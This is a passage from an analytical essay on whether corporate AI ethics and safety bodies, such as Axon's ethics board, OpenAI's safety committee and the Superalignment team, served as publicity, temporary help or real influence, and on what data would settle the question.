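Very few such conflicts are public. Axon's board broke up after one over the drone. OpenAI's committee has formally delayed models twice and still exists, but outsiders don't know how much the delays hurt the company. Meta's Oversight Board has criticized the company and kept its members, but it has lost part of its funding. The Superalignment team's dispute over computing power also counts in a sense, though it was about the team's own budget. Four cases, two of them ambiguous, are far too few to estimate how often these bodies survive such conflicts.

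The table records what happened to the bodies themselves, but their work may have continued. For every body except Twitter's team, there is at least some account of the work continuing, though it usually comes from the company itself. Past decisions can outlast both the body and its work. Axon, for example, kept face recognition off its cameras for more than three years after its board collapsed. The cases support the narrow conclusion that an internal team without outside protection can disappear quickly when a company's leaders or priorities change. They do not show that most such teams will disappear within a few years, or that their work always disappears with them.

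### Public relations, temporary help or real influence

People who accept the same list of closures still disagree about what the bodies were for.

The most cynical view is that these bodies are ethics-washing, meant mainly to keep regulators away. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites the testimony of Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, that the recommendations of the Partnership on AI, an industry group, "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda". Similarly, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* reviews research in which ethics helps a company's reputation while product plans and release dates determine its real decisions.

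Some of these bodies changed products, even in private, which would rarely happen if they existed only for publicity. Twitter dropped its cropping software because of its own team's findings, and OpenAI's committee delayed two models without announcing it. Several of the closed teams were also little known to the public until they closed, so they would have been a poor choice for publicity. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) warns that imprecise criticism of ethics-washing can turn into the opposite mistake, "ethics bashing". Google's advisory council fits the cynical view most easily, but even there the evidence is thin because the council never met.

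Companies prefer to say that the bodies were useful but temporary. In their account, a central team works out methods and trains others, and then product teams take over. Microsoft told Bove that it had worked since 2017 to "institutionalize this work" and had "hundreds" of people on it. An ethics team would then be like a venture division that closes when its job is done.

The teams mostly don't seem to have finished their work before they closed. Superalignment closed ten months into the four years it had set itself. The last seven members of Microsoft's team were too few to carry out their plans, and Twitter's researchers were rushing to publish. It is more believable that Google's Responsible Innovation team had finished its job, since it had five years to establish a review procedure and most of its reviewers moved together.

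A third view is that some bodies were effective while they lasted, which makes their short lives a loss. Axon's first board and Twitter's team fit this view best, since each got its way on a product decision. But both concessions required fairly little of the companies. Axon had no face-matching product to give up, and Twitter could let users' photos appear uncropped. The bodies did influence these small decisions, but that doesn't show that a company would have listened when more was at stake.

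The research on ethics workers fits this view better than the cynical one. People interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* said that their companies mostly reacted positively to their goals, but that they then met repeated obstacles in putting them into practice. A company can create a team with good intentions and still abandon it when the next launch is late. A team can also start out as sincere help and become mainly good publicity within a few years.

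### The data that would decide

A researcher could list every oversight body at, say, the 50 largest AI developers on a single date, including the ones nobody has written about, and follow them all for ten years. Because the list would exist before any of them closed, it would include both survivors and failures.

Each body would need a comparison team of similar size and age in the same company, such as a group that builds internal software tools. If the two kinds of team close at the same rate, ordinary reorganization explains most of the closures. If ethics teams close twice as often, and mostly in the months after an objection, the pessimist's second premise is right.

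The three views also predict different things about the work:

| What to measure | If mainly publicity | If useful but temporary | If effective while it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product changes the body obtained | Few, and mostly announced | Many at first, then fewer as product teams catch problems themselves | Many, including unannounced ones |
| Timing of the closure | When public attention fades | When methods and training are complete | When an objection or the team's budget becomes too expensive |
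| Problems caught after the closure | About as many as before | About as many as before | Noticeably fewer |

The last row alone can't show whether a team served as publicity or gave temporary help, because ending a useless team leaves the same gap as ending one that has finished its work. The first row can, if companies open their records. Those records would need to show what the company gave up for each change as well as how many objections the team raised, since a cautious team may raise only objections it expects to win.

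Most of this information is private, but some is becoming public through the governance documents that California's SB 53 requires from the largest developers. If companies name their safety bodies in those documents, a researcher can start the list without waiting for news of a closure.
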